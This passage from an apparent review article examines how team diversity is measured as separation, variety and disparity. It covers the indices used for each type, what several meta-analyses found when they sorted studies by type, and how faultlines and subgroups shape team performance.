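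Dividing a team's score by the maximum attainable at its size gives an index that runs from 0 to 1 for every team size. A more recent preprint, *Why Diversity Measures Are Not Comparable (and How to Fix It)*, extends the idea by deriving a maximum for each combination of diversity type, kind of scale and team size, with the stated aim of making indices of different types directly comparable. They become comparable only in that a score of .6 means 60 per cent of the possible maximum on any index. Scores of .6 for separation and .6 for variety are not necessarily equally large differences in any sense that matters to a team.

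Rescaling does not remove the effect of chance either. In the field of four disciplines, the attainable maximum is .667 for teams of three and .74 for teams of ten. Random teams of three average .50 ÷ .667 = .75 and random teams of ten average .675 ÷ .74 = .91, so larger teams still score higher. A researcher who wants to know how close a team came to its limit should divide by the maximum, while one who wants to rule out a false link with size should use the n − 1 correction.

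Disparity indices can also mislead when nobody can have zero. Solanas and colleagues imagine ten people whose pay must lie between $25,000 and $60,000. If one earns the most and nine earn the least, the Gini coefficient is .11. If five earn the most and five the least, it is .21, so the evenly split team appears more unequal than the one with a single high earner. They suggest subtracting the $25,000 floor from everyone's pay, which raises the coefficients to .90 and .50 and restores the expected order. The result then describes only the pay above the floor, which is reasonable if the theory is about competition for the extra money, but less so if it is about how members see their whole salaries.

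*diversity-package* (Solanas, Selvam and colleagues, 2015) provides functions for calculating all six indices in R, a free programming language for statistics.

### Pairs

In a team of two, separation, variety and disparity all reach their maximum in the same pattern. If one member scores 0 and the other 7, half the team is at each end of the scale (maximum separation), no two members share a category (maximum variety), and one member has everything (maximum disparity). In a team of eight, the three maximums have different patterns (split, spread and top-heavy), but in a team of two the researcher can identify the type only from the attribute and the theory.

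The indices also carry less information for pairs. Blau's index can only be 0 or .5, so it records only whether the two people match. The SD is half the difference between their scores, and the CV is twice the Gini coefficient. If one person earns $20,000 and the other $60,000, the CV is .50 and the Gini coefficient is .25. Reporting both as a check, which is useful for larger teams, therefore adds no information for pairs.

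Chance distorts the diversity scores of pairs more than those of larger teams. Random pairs from the field of four disciplines average .375 on Blau's index, half the field's value, so the correction doubles their scores. A pair also has no majority to outvote a dissenter and no third member to mediate. Analysing pairs separately is usually safer than mixing them with larger teams.

### From the team to the field

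The diversity missing from small teams is still present in the field, as differences between teams. If sixteen researchers, four from each of four disciplines, work in four teams of four, the field's Blau's index is .75 however they divide up, but each team's index can range from 0 to .75.

| Composition of each team | Average within teams | Between teams | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people from one discipline | 0 | .75 | .75 |
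| Two people from each of two disciplines | .50 | .25 | .75 |
| One person from each discipline | .75 | 0 | .75 |

The last column is always the sum of the two before it. If wₜ is the share of the field's people who belong to team t, Bₜ that team's Blau's index, pₖₜ the share of its members in discipline k, and Pₖ the share of the whole field in that discipline, then

field's index = Σₜ wₜ × Bₜ + Σₜ wₜ × Σₖ (pₖₜ − Pₖ)²

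The first part is the average diversity within teams, and the second measures how far each team's mix departs from the field's. In a single-discipline team, one discipline has a share of 1 and the other three have 0, while each has .25 in the field. The squared differences are .5625 for the first discipline and .0625 for each of the others, which add up to .75. Teachman's index splits the same way, with a different formula for the second part.

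A field's variance also splits into a part within teams and a part between them. It equals the average of the teams' variances plus the variance of the teams' averages, with each team weighted by its size. Suppose four people in a field rate a policy 1 and four rate it 7, which gives a variance of 9. If one team has the scores 1, 1, 1, 7 and the other has 1, 7, 7, 7, each team has a variance of 6.75. The team averages are 2.5 and 5.5, which have a variance of 2.25, and the two parts add up to 9. Standard deviations do not add up this way, because each team's SD is 2.60 and the SD of the team averages is 1.50, which sum to more than the field's SD of 3.

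These sums work only for the formulas that divide by n. With the n − 1 correction, each fully mixed team of four has a Blau's index of 1 but the field of sixteen has only .80, so the teams would appear more diverse than the field that contains them.

The split also explains the low scores of random teams. In a large field, random teams of n members leave on average 1/n of the field's diversity between teams, which is a third for teams of three and a tenth for teams of ten. Researchers often report the between-team share of variance, called eta-squared, as a sign that members of the same team resemble one another. But random assignment alone produces an average eta-squared of about .33 in teams of three, a value that would be striking in teams of ten. *Group Size and Measures of Group-Level Properties* (1998), by researchers at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, explains when eta-squared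 is biased and how to correct it for unequal groups.

The Gini coefficient does not split as cleanly. Suppose that four scientists in two teams of two have 1, 3, 5 and 7 publications, which gives the field a Gini coefficient of .3125. The within-team part is the sum of the teams' coefficients, each weighted by the team's share of the people multiplied by its share of the publications. If the teams are {1, 3} and {5, 7}, inequality within teams contributes .0625 and inequality between team averages .25, which add up to the total. If the teams are {1, 5} and {3, 7}, each part is .125, leaving .0625 of the total unaccounted for.

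The remainder appears because the publication counts in the second pair of teams overlap. The scientist with 5 publications has more than the scientist with 3, although her team has the lower average, and neither part captures that comparison. Researchers who want to divide inequality into two parts without a remainder can use the Theil index instead.

### Effects that need people to work together

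A field-wide score cannot test a prediction about how colleagues interact. Dislike between people with opposed values, silence in front of a powerful colleague, and failure to mention a fact that only one member knows all arise among people who deal with one another, so the within-team part of the score is the relevant one. If every team in a field draws on a single discipline, the field can have an index of .75 even though no team has the variety that could help it pool its knowledge.

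Other benefits require only that someone in the field has the right knowledge. Suppose that one of four disciplines has the method that will solve a problem, and nobody knows which. Four single-discipline teams, one from each discipline, will try all four methods. If four mixed teams each pick one method at random, at least one team will pick the right method only 68 per cent of the time (1 − .75⁴). But if the solution requires two methods together, the single-discipline teams will fail unless they read one another's work, while a mixed team already knows both. The atypical teams that Modi and colleagues describe, whose members' attributes are rare in the field, also add to the field's range, whether or not their members differ from one another.

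Researchers may leave colleagues they disagree with and join those they agree with, which lowers the variance of opinion within teams and raises the variance between them by the same amount. In the policy example, the eight people could end up in one team of four who all rate the policy 1 and another of four who all rate it 7. Neither team would have any separation, and both would probably be more cohesive, but the field would still have a variance of 9. Anyone who wanted the two sides to test each other's arguments would have to arrange that outside the teams.

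Resentment over pay is an intermediate case, because people need to know what others earn but don't need to work with them. A team whose four members all earn $30,000 has a Gini coefficient of 0, but its members may leave if they learn that a neighbouring team earns twice as much. A study that measured disparity only within teams would record those departures as coming from a perfectly equal team.

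## What meta-analyses found when they compared the types

If opposite effects of separation and variety cancel out in the overall averages, sorting the studies by type should show a negative average effect for separation and a positive one for variety. At least four meta-analyses have used some version of this sorting, and only one found roughly that pattern.

### Splitting each attribute by type

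Bell, Villado and colleagues (2011) pooled 323 correlations from 92 studies. They estimated how diversity in each attribute relates to team performance and, where they could, made separate estimates by type of diversity. The table gives their main estimates, with confidence intervals (the range of values the data leave plausible) in parentheses. Functional background is the kind of work a person has done, such as marketing or engineering. The figures for age, sex and race come from field studies and exclude laboratory experiments.

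| Attribute | Separation | Variety | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional background | | .11 (.05 to .15) | |
| Tenure in the organisation | −.03 (−.08 to .04) | .06 (−.05 to .16) | .04 (−.01 to .10) |
| Tenure in the team | | | −.04 (−.10 to .01) |
| Age | .04 (−.10 to .18) | .01 (−.06 to .07) | −.04 (−.08 to .02) |
| Sex | −.01 (−.17 to .14) | −.09 (−.12 to −.04) | |
| Race | | −.13 (−.18 to −.06) | |

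The results for functional background match what theories of variety predict. The correlation was higher for creativity and innovation (.18) than for efficiency (.03), and higher in design and cross-functional teams (.16) than in top management teams (.07).

Only tenure in the organisation, age and sex have estimates for both separation and variety. For tenure, variety has the better result, as expected. For age, separation has the better result, and for sex, variety looks more harmful than separation. The intervals overlap in all three cases, so these estimates do not show that the type of diversity made any difference.

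For sex, the choice of index could hardly have produced a difference. If women make up a share p of a team and a researcher codes men as 0 and women as 1, the squared SD is p × (1 − p). Blau's index is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2 × p × (1 − p), exactly twice the squared SD. A team of eight with two women, for example, has an SD of .43 and a Blau's index of .375. Any team that scores higher on one index also scores higher on the other, so the gap between −.01 and −.09 must come almost entirely from differences between the studies, such as which teams they covered.

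The attribute mattered more than the type of diversity. Functional background and race are both classed as variety, but their correlations are .11 and −.13, and their intervals are far apart. Wei and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast in a meta-analysis of innovation. Variety in task-related attributes correlated with innovation at .11. Variety in "relations-oriented" attributes, which usually include sex, race and age, correlated with it at −.09, though the interval just includes zero.

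Harrison and Klein could reply that race in these studies is a form of separation, not variety. If the explanation is that colleagues of different races trust each other less, the theory is about separation, and researchers use Blau's index only because race comes in categories. This reply is reasonable, but it means that sorting studies by index is not the same as sorting them by type.

### One average for each type

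A Chinese-language meta-analysis by X. Wei and colleagues (2015), covering 345 correlations from 137 studies, comes closest to the pattern the theory predicts. It is separate from the article on measures of disparity that Wei, Allen and Liu published the same year. Wallrich and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that its average correlation with performance, corrected for measurement error, was .07 for variety, −.04 for separation and .00 for disparity. Only the correlation for variety differed significantly from zero.

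Those figures are not enough to conclude that variety and separation have different effects. One correlation can be significant and another not even when the difference between them is not significant, so that difference needs its own test. Researchers also tend to measure different attributes for each type. They nearly always measure functional background as variety, and they usually measure age with the SD or the CV. A gap of .11 between the types could therefore come from the difference in attributes.

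The .00 for disparity is weak evidence about unequal pay or power, because this meta-analysis dealt with demographic attributes. Greer and colleagues' −.08 for hierarchy is a better guide to those inequalities.

### A registered test with 2,638 correlations

Wallrich and colleagues wrote their 2024 meta-analysis as a registered report, which means the journal accepted the hypotheses and methods before systematic data collection began. This makes it harder for researchers to adjust a hypothesis once they know the results. They searched in 13 languages and screened an estimated 50,000 sources. The 615 reports they kept contain 646 samples of teams, about a third from the United States and a fifth from China. They left out very small teams, very large teams and most student teams. They also left out studies that dealt only with disparity, such as differences in salary or authority, so the largest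 test of the typology covers only separation and variety.

They decided in advance that a correlation between −.1 and .1 was too small to matter. To the ordinary significance test, which checks whether the data rule out zero, they added equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect as large as .1. The table shows the average correlation for each of their three groups of attributes, and the range in which they estimate the true correlation lies in 80 per cent of situations.

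| Kind of diversity | Main attributes | Correlations | Average | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 1,105 | .014 | −.18 to .21 |
| Cognitive | Level and subject of education | 747 | .020 | −.17 to .21 |
| Job-related | Tenure, function | 786 | .042 | −.15 to .23 |
| All | | 2,638 | .024 | −.17 to .22 |

The average correlations are all positive, but for every group the equivalence tests ruled out an average as large as .1. By Rosenthal and Rubin's method, a correlation of .024 means that about 51 per cent of more diverse teams succeed, compared with 49 per cent of less diverse teams.

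If the true correlations between diversity and performance follow a bell curve, about 31 per cent are above .1 and about 20 per cent are below −.1. So in roughly half of all situations, Wallrich and colleagues would count the link, positive or negative, as substantial.

About 92 per cent of the variance in the correlations was between results from the same sample of teams, and less than 2 per cent was between samples. Correlations from the same sample can differ in the attribute, the diversity index or the performance measure. One would expect this pattern if "diversity" covers several different things, but it does not show that separation, variety and disparity are the right way to divide them.

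Some of the variation depended on the type of work. The average correlation was .058 for research and development teams and .020 for other teams. It was .056 for measures of creativity and innovation and .020 for other measures. Correlations were also more positive for complex tasks when the diversity was cognitive or job-related, but not when it was demographic. Wallrich and colleagues had predicted a correlation above .1 for complex tasks, but it was lower. They had planned to grade complexity with an existing scale but found it too ambiguous to apply consistently, so they graded tasks by the education or expertise required. By that measure, professional sport is highly complex, which may not be the kind of complexity meant in information-processing theory.

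When Wallrich and colleagues looked at single attributes, they found that diversity of degree subject, function and nationality had small but significant positive correlations with performance. Diversity of age, race, education level and values did not. They suggest that the first group of attributes reflects different bodies of knowledge and the second reflects social identities. This is close to the distinction between variety and separation, but they drew it after seeing the results. They also admit that gender and tenure do not fit, because both had positive correlations.

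### Where Blau's index belongs

The plan also included a direct test of the typology. Hypothesis 8 predicted that diversity would correlate more positively with performance "where it is measured as variety rather than separation". The reasoning was that variety better indicates the breadth of a team's knowledge, while separation better indicates how likely the team is to split into factions.

The difficulty is how the plan distinguished variety from separation. It defined variety as the number of categories in a team or, for a numerical attribute, the range from the lowest score to the highest. It classed measures that also take account of distance between members as separation, such as the relative shares of the categories and the SD. Blau's index is built from category shares, so this wording makes it a measure of separation, although Harrison and Klein class it as a measure of variety.

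Under the plan's wording, the number of disciplines in Team V (eight) measures variety, but the team's Blau's index of .875 measures separation. The range is no better as a measure of variety. On a 1 to 7 scale, it is 6 whether a team is split between the two ends, is spread evenly across the scale, or has seven members who choose 1 and one who chooses 7.

In the results section, Wallrich and colleagues classify the indices differently, listing both Teachman's index and Blau's as measures of variety. In the discussion, they describe race as "almost exclusively measured as variety, e.g., with the Blau index". Their list of departures from the plan does not mention a change in classification. They most likely coded Blau's index as Harrison and Klein do and worded the plan carelessly. The table compares the three classifications for the four most common indices.

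| Index | Share of all correlations | Harrison and Klein | Wording of the plan | Results section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blau's index | 35.9% | Variety | Separation | Variety |
| Teachman's index | 4.0% | Variety | Separation | Variety |
| Coefficient of variation | 16.1% | Disparity | Not named | Separation |
| Standard deviation | 13.5% | Separation | Separation | Separation |

If the coders had followed the plan's wording, at least 53 per cent of the correlations would have counted as separation, or about 70 per cent with the CV included. Variety would have consisted mainly of counts and ranges, each less than 4 per cent of the data. A count of categories tends to rise with team size, since three people cannot come from more than three disciplines. Wallrich and colleagues excluded some studies for that reason, which would have shrunk the variety group further. Comparing nearly all the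 data with a small, odd remainder could not have tested the typology.

The comparison makes more sense with Blau's index classed as variety, but the types still do not match Harrison and Klein's. More than half of the correlations from the two indices classed as separation come from the coefficient of variation (CV), which measures disparity. As Sørensen showed for tenure, the CV can also pick up an effect of the team's average.

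The test found no significant difference between variety and separation, and the classification explained 0.04 per cent of the variation in the correlations. Wallrich and colleagues call this a weak test because the choice of index depended so closely on the attribute. Variety and separation each accounted for at least a tenth of the correlations only for education level, tenure and age. For each of the other attributes, nearly all researchers had used the same type of index, so the test was largely comparing attributes. If variety had an advantage of .05 but researchers used Blau's index for attributes whose effects were .05 worse, the test would have found no difference.

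They therefore compared the two types within each of those three attributes. Education level and age showed no reliable difference. For tenure, the average correlation was .092 when studies used measures of variety and .027 when they used measures of separation (p = .070). If the type never mattered, three independent tests would still have about a one in five chance of producing at least one p-value that low. Bell and colleagues' estimates for tenure in the organisation differ in the same direction. This gives some support, though the two results are not independent because Wallrich and colleagues drew on the articles in Bell's meta-analysis. Tenure is the best candidate for an attribute where the type of index matters, but the evidence is weak.

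### Indices that do not match the hypothesis

Original studies that chose an index poorly suited to their theory may be a larger problem than how meta-analysts classify those studies. In the methods sections that Wallrich and colleagues read, Harrison and Klein's article seemed to be the most frequent citation, but researchers mostly used it only to justify one formula for numerical data and another for categorical data. Few explained why their hypothesis called for separation, variety or disparity.

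*Let's Fix Diversity Measurement for Continuous Variables*, a preprint on this mismatch for age and tenure, reviews 95 papers and concludes that most of their hypotheses concern variety while most of their measures reflect separation. A researcher might argue, for example, that a team benefits from having members of many ages. By that argument, a team of eight people aged 25, 30, 35 and so on up to 60 should do better than a team with four people aged 25 and four aged 60. But the first team has an SD of 11.5 years and a CV of .27, while the second has an SD of 17.5 years and a CV of .41. If having many ages does help, the team with only two ages gets the higher diversity score but performs worse, so a true benefit could appear as no effect or as harm.

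Researchers can sort ages into bands and compute Blau's index, but this discards information about how far apart the ages are. With ten-year bands starting at 30, people aged 29 and 30 fall into different categories, while people aged 30 and 39 fall into the same one. The preprint proposes a Coverage and Evenness Index, which measures variety directly on a numerical scale, and its simulation suggests that the index makes real effects easier to detect. The simulation doesn't establish whether the index is useful with real teams, because it can only show that the index works well when variety drives the outcome.

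### Opposite effects inside the same team

The averages may also be weak because a single kind of diversity can help and harm the same team at once. According to the categorization-elaboration model, which van Knippenberg and colleagues proposed in 2004, any difference between members may improve performance by making them discuss information more thoroughly, and may worsen it by setting off social categorization. If diversity correlates at .30 with both processes, and these change performance by +.30 and −.30, the two effects are +.09 and −.09, which sum to zero.

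In *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor tested this with 218 studies covering 37,192 teams. The published studies in the sample date from 1984 to 2016. They first pooled the correlations between every pair of variables, then fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of linked regressions estimated together. Its paths run from six attributes (gender, age, ethnicity, education, function and experience) to the two processes, and from those to performance.

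The results largely supported the second half of the model. Teams with more social categorization exchanged less information (a correlation of −.58) and did worse on objective measures of performance (a path of −.26), and teams that exchanged more information received better performance ratings (.26). The first half was not supported, because none of the six attributes had a significant simple correlation with social categorization or information exchange. In the full model, the only significant path from an attribute was from ethnic diversity to information exchange, and its direction was the opposite of the one predicted (−.07). Multiplying it by .26 gives an effect of about −.02 on rated performance.

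These results count against the explanation that two large opposite effects cancel out, because diversity would then have to be strongly linked to both processes. For functional background, the plausible correlations with information exchange run from −.08 to .18. Raising rated performance by just .05 through information exchange would require a correlation of about .19.

The test has limitations, however. Each estimate of a link between an attribute and a process comes from only 7 to 19 studies. Few researchers had measured social categorization, so Reineke and colleagues used low cohesion, commitment or identification instead. But a team can lack cohesion without having divided into groups. Reineke and colleagues also grouped diversity by attribute rather than by type. The studies they pooled used the SD or the CV for age and experience, and mainly Blau's or Teachman's index for function.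 If experience sometimes acts as variety and sometimes as disparity, its effects could cancel out in the pooled estimates that the model uses.

Traylor, Dinh and colleagues also tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 406 effects from 38,304 teams. They looked only at demographic diversity and found more social categorization in more diverse teams. This supports the first step of the harmful path for at least one class of attributes, so Reineke and colleagues' null result is not conclusive.

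### Ratings, causes and curves

In *Defying conventional wisdom*, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) pooled 612 correlations from 146 studies and argued that the usual finding, that job-related diversity helps performance and demographic diversity harms it, may partly reflect raters' biases. A supervisor who expects mixed teams to struggle may rate them lower whatever they produce. Ethnic diversity correlated with performance at −.14 when someone rated the team and at −.01 on objective measures. For functional background, the correlations were .12 and .06.

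*Diversity and Team Performance*, a manuscript version of the meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues, reports averages of .025 for both demographic and job-related diversity when only objective measures are counted. The average for cognitive diversity is .020, the same as in the full data. Restricting the data removes the gap between job-related and demographic diversity, although the differences between the full and restricted results were not statistically significant. This also weakens the case for reading the contrast between function and race in Bell's estimates as a contrast between variety and separation.

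Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. A profitable company may attract specialists from more fields, which would make variety look like a cause of success when it is a result. A struggling company may bring in outsiders, which would hide a real benefit. Wallrich and colleagues argue that the absence of substantial correlations is still informative, because strong causal effects should produce some correlation. That is probably right for effects that are strong everywhere, but less so for effects that vary between teams, and their 80 per cent range suggests that many do.

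Teams also often have only partial control over the outcome being measured. Top management teams make up 43 per cent of the data, and their performance is often measured by the company's financial results, which depend on much besides how a few executives work together. The average correlation was .011 for company finances and .033 for other outcomes.

A correlation also captures only the straight-line part of a relationship. If the benefits of variety diminish as variety increases, or if teams do best at a middle level of diversity, a correlation may understate the link or miss it. Of the 534 English-language reports in the meta-analysis, 33 tested for a curve, and most of the 26 that had predicted one found at least partial support for it. But only one properly tested whether performance rises and then falls. The other tests could not distinguish a peak from a benefit that levels off.

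A better comparison of the types would use the members' original scores. From every member's age or years of service, a researcher could compute indices of separation, variety and disparity for the same teams and relate each to the same outcome, so the attribute would no longer change along with the index. Wallrich and colleagues recommend pooling original datasets to study curved relationships, and the same data could show whether separation and variety have different effects.

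## When one team shows all three types

Each of Harrison and Klein's three hospital research teams illustrates one type of diversity, but a real team can have all three at once. If the eight specialists of Team V disagreed about interpretive research and one of them was a renowned professor, the team would have separation in opinion and disparity in standing as well as variety in discipline.

### How one type leads to another

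Variety can produce separation because training teaches people not only facts but also what counts as good evidence. An anthropologist learns to trust long observation of a few patients, while a micro-economist learns to trust statistics on thousands. If a manager hires both for their knowledge, the two may also disagree about method.

When variety and separation are correlated across teams, a study that measures only variety picks up part of the effect of separation. Suppose the correlation is .50. Suppose also that a one standard deviation increase in variety raises performance by .15 standard deviations when separation is held constant, and the same increase in separation lowers it by .20 when variety is held constant. Variety will then correlate with performance at .15 − (.50 × .20) = .05, and a researcher might conclude that it hardly matters. A regression that includes both indices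 would recover the .15.

Disparity can also produce separation, because people with a large share of something usually want to keep the arrangement that gave it to them. But a team with less disparity can have more separation. In a team of eight, if one member controls the whole budget and rates the arrangement 7 for fairness while the other seven rate it 1, the SD of the ratings is 1.98 and the Gini coefficient of budgets is .875. If four members control equal parts of the budget and rate the arrangement 7, while the four who control none rate it 1, the SD is 3 and the Gini coefficient is .50.

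Separation can in turn add variety. The four admirers of interpretive research in Team S might bring in a linguist to support their case, and their opponents might bring in a statistician. The team would gain two disciplines, but each side would have a reason to discount what the other side's expert knows.

All of this is conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to follow teams over time, and Wallrich and colleagues found no reliable longitudinal evidence in the 615 reports they examined, even on the much more studied link between diversity and performance.

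### How one type changes the effect of another

Harrison and Klein's article reported no new data, so their ideas about combinations of types are also conjectures. One is that disparity can cancel the benefit of variety, because specialists keep quiet in front of a dominant colleague. Suppose eight specialists from different disciplines each know one relevant fact and have a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it. On average the team hears 2.4 facts. If one member is so eminent that the other seven have only a 10 per cent chance of speaking up, the average falls to 1.0 (0.3 + 7 × 0.1). Blau's index for discipline is .875 in both cases.

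The loss should be smaller if rank follows relevant expertise. Experiments by Tarakci and colleagues support this for performance in general. But matching rank to expertise helps most when one person can answer the question alone. In a hidden-profile task, even the most expert leader needs facts that only junior colleagues have.

Separation may also keep a team from benefiting from its variety. A member who expects colleagues to use a fact against them has a reason to withhold it. Studies have found that teams whose members differ more in values tend to cooperate less and share less information, and that groups that cooperate more tend to share more of it. These findings don't show that the same amount of variety helps a divided team less. To test that, a researcher has to measure separation and variety in the same teams and include their product in the regression.

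The hidden-profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggests that complete agreement can also waste variety. Wallrich and colleagues cite a related suggestion that communication difficulties can improve a discussion because members have to spell out assumptions they would otherwise leave unsaid.

Separation can therefore block sharing when members have opposed values or goals, and encourage it when they only favour different answers. A team that wants to use its variety probably needs to agree on its purpose and disagree somewhat about the answer. A single "opinion diversity" score would mix these two kinds of disagreement.

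### Whether shared authority makes diversity pay

Wallrich and colleagues planned to test directly how authority changes the effect of diversity. In Hypothesis 7, they predicted that diversity would be more positively linked to performance in teams with low authority differentiation, where members decide largely by consensus, than in teams where some members can decide for the rest. They reasoned that trust matters more when authority is concentrated and that diverse teams find trust harder to build.

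They could not run the test because too few of the original studies had the necessary information. The same was true of psychological safety, the shared sense that speaking up will not be punished, which is probably the closest measure of whether junior specialists stay silent. Even a successful test of Hypothesis 7 would not have identified the mechanism, since distrust among equals and silence in front of a superior could produce the same result.

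They did find indirect evidence. Correlations between diversity and performance were more positive in settings with lower power distance, where people are less accepting of unequal power. But the settings differ in many other ways, and a team in an egalitarian country can still have a domineering leader. Wallrich and colleagues suggest only that a culture which distributes power may help diverse teams, and call for further research.

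The closest pooled team-level evidence comes from Greer and colleagues, who found that hierarchy did more harm in teams whose members had different specialised skills. This fits the conjecture that disparity keeps teams from making full use of their variety, but the cause could also be that specialists resent orders from people outside their field.

Direct tests are lacking partly because they require more teams than most original studies include. If variety correlated with performance at .15 in egalitarian teams and −.05 in hierarchical ones, a researcher would need about 780 teams, half of each kind, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

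Research suggests that the effect of unequal power on learning depends on how high-ranking members use their power. In their 2011 review, *Power, Status, and Learning in Organizations*, Bunderson and Reagans concluded that differences in power and status can weaken shared goals, discourage experiments and reduce knowledge sharing. They also found evidence that these effects are milder when high-ranking members care about the group's interests, and that such members can encourage others to learn.

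Van der Vegt, de Jong and colleagues (2010), in *Power Asymmetry and Learning in Teams*, found that feedback made a similar difference. Unequal power was associated with more learning when members received feedback on the team's performance, and with less when they received feedback on individual performance. This may be because team feedback encourages powerful members to draw on what the others know, while individual feedback encourages everyone to protect their own record.

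*Diversity and Inequality in Management Teams* (Bunderson and van der Vegt, 2018) reviews research on two kinds of difference within top teams. Horizontal differences are in kind or outlook, such as function or values, and vertical differences are in power, status or pay. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, although every management team has both. For example, a finance director and a marketing director differ in what they know, and one may also have more influence over the chief executive.

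Vertical differences correspond to disparity. Horizontal differences include both separation and variety, so a study that sorted differences only into vertical and horizontal could still average a harmful effect of separation with a helpful effect of variety. More recently, *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* observes that research has continued to neglect how social processes, such as division into groups, interact with informational ones, such as pooling knowledge.

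### Faultlines

How attributes combine within a team also matters. In 1998, Lau and Murnighan introduced the idea of faultlines, potential dividing lines that split a team into subgroups by one or more attributes. A faultline is stronger when more attributes divide the team in the same place. Lau and Murnighan compared it to a crack in the earth's crust, which can go unnoticed until something puts pressure on it. For example, a team of young engineers and older psychologists may work well together until a proposal to cut the pension scheme divides them.

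Strong faultlines need a moderate amount of difference. If all members are alike, nothing can divide them, and if all eight have different disciplines, as in Team V, discipline alone produces no subgroups.

The table shows two teams of eight. Each member has a discipline, a rating from 1 to 7 of how much the team should rely on statistics, and an amount they can spend without approval.

| Member | Aligned team | Crosscutting team |
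|---|---|---|
| 1 | Psychologist, 1, $10,000 | Psychologist, 1, $10,000 |
| 2 | Psychologist, 1, $10,000 | Psychologist, 1, $30,000 |
| 3 | Psychologist, 1, $10,000 | Psychologist, 7, $10,000 |
| 4 | Psychologist, 1, $10,000 | Psychologist, 7, $30,000 |
| 5 | Engineer, 7, $30,000 | Engineer, 1, $10,000 |
| 6 | Engineer, 7, $30,000 | Engineer, 1, $30,000 |
| 7 | Engineer, 7, $30,000 | Engineer, 7, $10,000 |
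| 8 | Engineer, 7, $30,000 | Engineer, 7, $30,000 |

Both teams have four psychologists and four engineers, four ratings of 1 and four of 7, and four small budgets and four large ones. Both therefore have an SD of 3 for opinion, a Blau's index of .50 for discipline and a Gini coefficient of .25 for budgets. In the aligned team, whenever a psychologist and an engineer disagree about statistics, the psychologist also has the smaller budget. In the crosscutting team, every psychologist has the same opinion and the same budget as at least one engineer.

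Comparing the members in pairs shows the difference. A team of eight has 28 pairs.

| Attributes the pair has in common | Pairs in the aligned team | Pairs in the crosscutting team |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 12 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 12 |
| One | 0 | 12 |
| None | 16 | 4 |

In both teams, the average pair has 36 ÷ 28, or about 1.3, attributes in common. In the aligned team, some pairs share every attribute and the rest share none. Because each index covers only one attribute, adding more indices to a regression, or multiplying them together, cannot distinguish the two teams.

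Researchers therefore need a measure that covers all the attributes together. One common approach is to try every way of dividing the team into two subgroups and keep the division that accounts for the largest share of the total variance across all attributes. With the three attributes weighted equally, the best division accounts for 100 per cent in the aligned team and 33 per cent in the crosscutting one. The result depends on the attributes and weights the researcher chooses. If the researcher added gender, and each discipline had two men and two women, the aligned team's figure would fall to 75 per cent, although its members would be divided over method and money exactly as before.

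Lau and Murnighan expected strong faultlines to weaken cohesion and make consensus harder to reach. *Why do faultlines matter?* (2007) used a computer model with four simple mechanisms to examine which assumptions this prediction needs. In the model, people like those who resemble them, dislike those who differ, and shift their opinions towards people they like and away from people they dislike. The model produced these harmful effects even when members' opinions initially had no correlation with their demographic characteristics.

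To see how this could happen, suppose that discipline and budget still coincide in the aligned team, but opinions are mixed, and by chance the psychologists average 3.5 and the engineers 4.5. Members listen mostly to people like themselves, so each subgroup settles near its own average. The subgroups now also differ in opinion, so they dislike each other more and move further apart. If discipline and budget cut across each other instead, each member shares at least one of them with five of their seven colleagues, compared with three in the aligned case, so fewer people reject one another completely. On these assumptions, a difference in kind and a difference in resources can create separation that was not there at the start, though a model cannot show how often this happens.

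Researchers also disagree about how the effects of faultlines change over time. Wallrich and colleagues cite the view that short-lived teams can ignore their faultlines, which cause more trouble the longer members work together. Another view is that faultlines may emerge only after something unrelated goes wrong and members blame their differences. Longer acquaintance might instead weaken stereotypes. In the 2024 meta-analysis, how long teams had worked together made no substantial difference to the link between diversity and performance. However, that finding is based on the ordinary indices, which are the same for aligned and crosscutting teams, so it is only weak evidence about faultlines.

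### Subgroups based on identity, resources or knowledge

If faultlines divide teams into subgroups, the consequences may depend on what each subgroup's members have in common. In *A theory of subgroups in work teams*, Carton and Cummings (2012) proposed that subgroups are based on three factors: identity, resources and knowledge. An earlier conference paper, *A faultline-based model of team leadership* (2009), called the corresponding subgroups cliques, coalitions and cohorts.

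The three kinds of subgroup correspond to Harrison and Klein's types of diversity. People who share values or a social identity may form a clique that keeps its distance from others, as in separation. People with similar amounts of power or money may form a coalition to defend or increase their share, as in disparity. People with the same expertise may form a cohort that approaches problems in the same way, and several cohorts give the team several approaches, as in variety.

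In *The impact of subgroup type and subgroup configurational properties*, Carton and Cummings (2013) tested part of the theory on 326 work teams in one multinational organisation. They developed and validated an algorithm that identifies a team's likely subgroups from its members' characteristics, then measured how many subgroups there were and how equal they were in size. They compared identity-based subgroups with knowledge-based ones and left out resource-based subgroups.

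For identity, they predicted that two subgroups would harm performance more than any other number, because each side then faces a single rival. They expected equal subgroups to do more harm than unequal ones. For knowledge, they predicted that three or more subgroups would be better than two, two better than one or none, and equal subgroups better than unequal ones. The results supported these predictions.

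The table applies them to four ways of dividing a team of eight.

| Sizes of subgroups | Blau's index | Performance if subgroups rest on identity | Performance if subgroups rest on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Better than with two subgroups | Lowest |
| 6 and 2 | .375 | Better than 4 and 4 | Worse than 4 and 4 |
| 4 and 4 | .50 | Lowest | Better than 6 and 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | .75 | Better than with two subgroups | Highest |

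For subgroups based on knowledge, performance rises steadily with Blau's index, as theories of variety predict. For subgroups based on identity, performance falls until the team splits into two equal halves, the pattern Harrison and Klein call maximum separation, and then recovers as the team breaks into smaller groups. Across a sample with all four arrangements, the correlation for identity could therefore be close to zero even if identity strongly affected performance. This could be one reason why meta-analyses find such small average effects for demographic diversity, which is usually measured with Blau's index.

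Carton and Cummings also suggest that the number of subgroups and their balance affect each other, in a way that depends on the type, so the ranking may not hold for every combination. The table leaves this out. All 326 teams also came from one organisation, whose culture may have made some identities more divisive than others.

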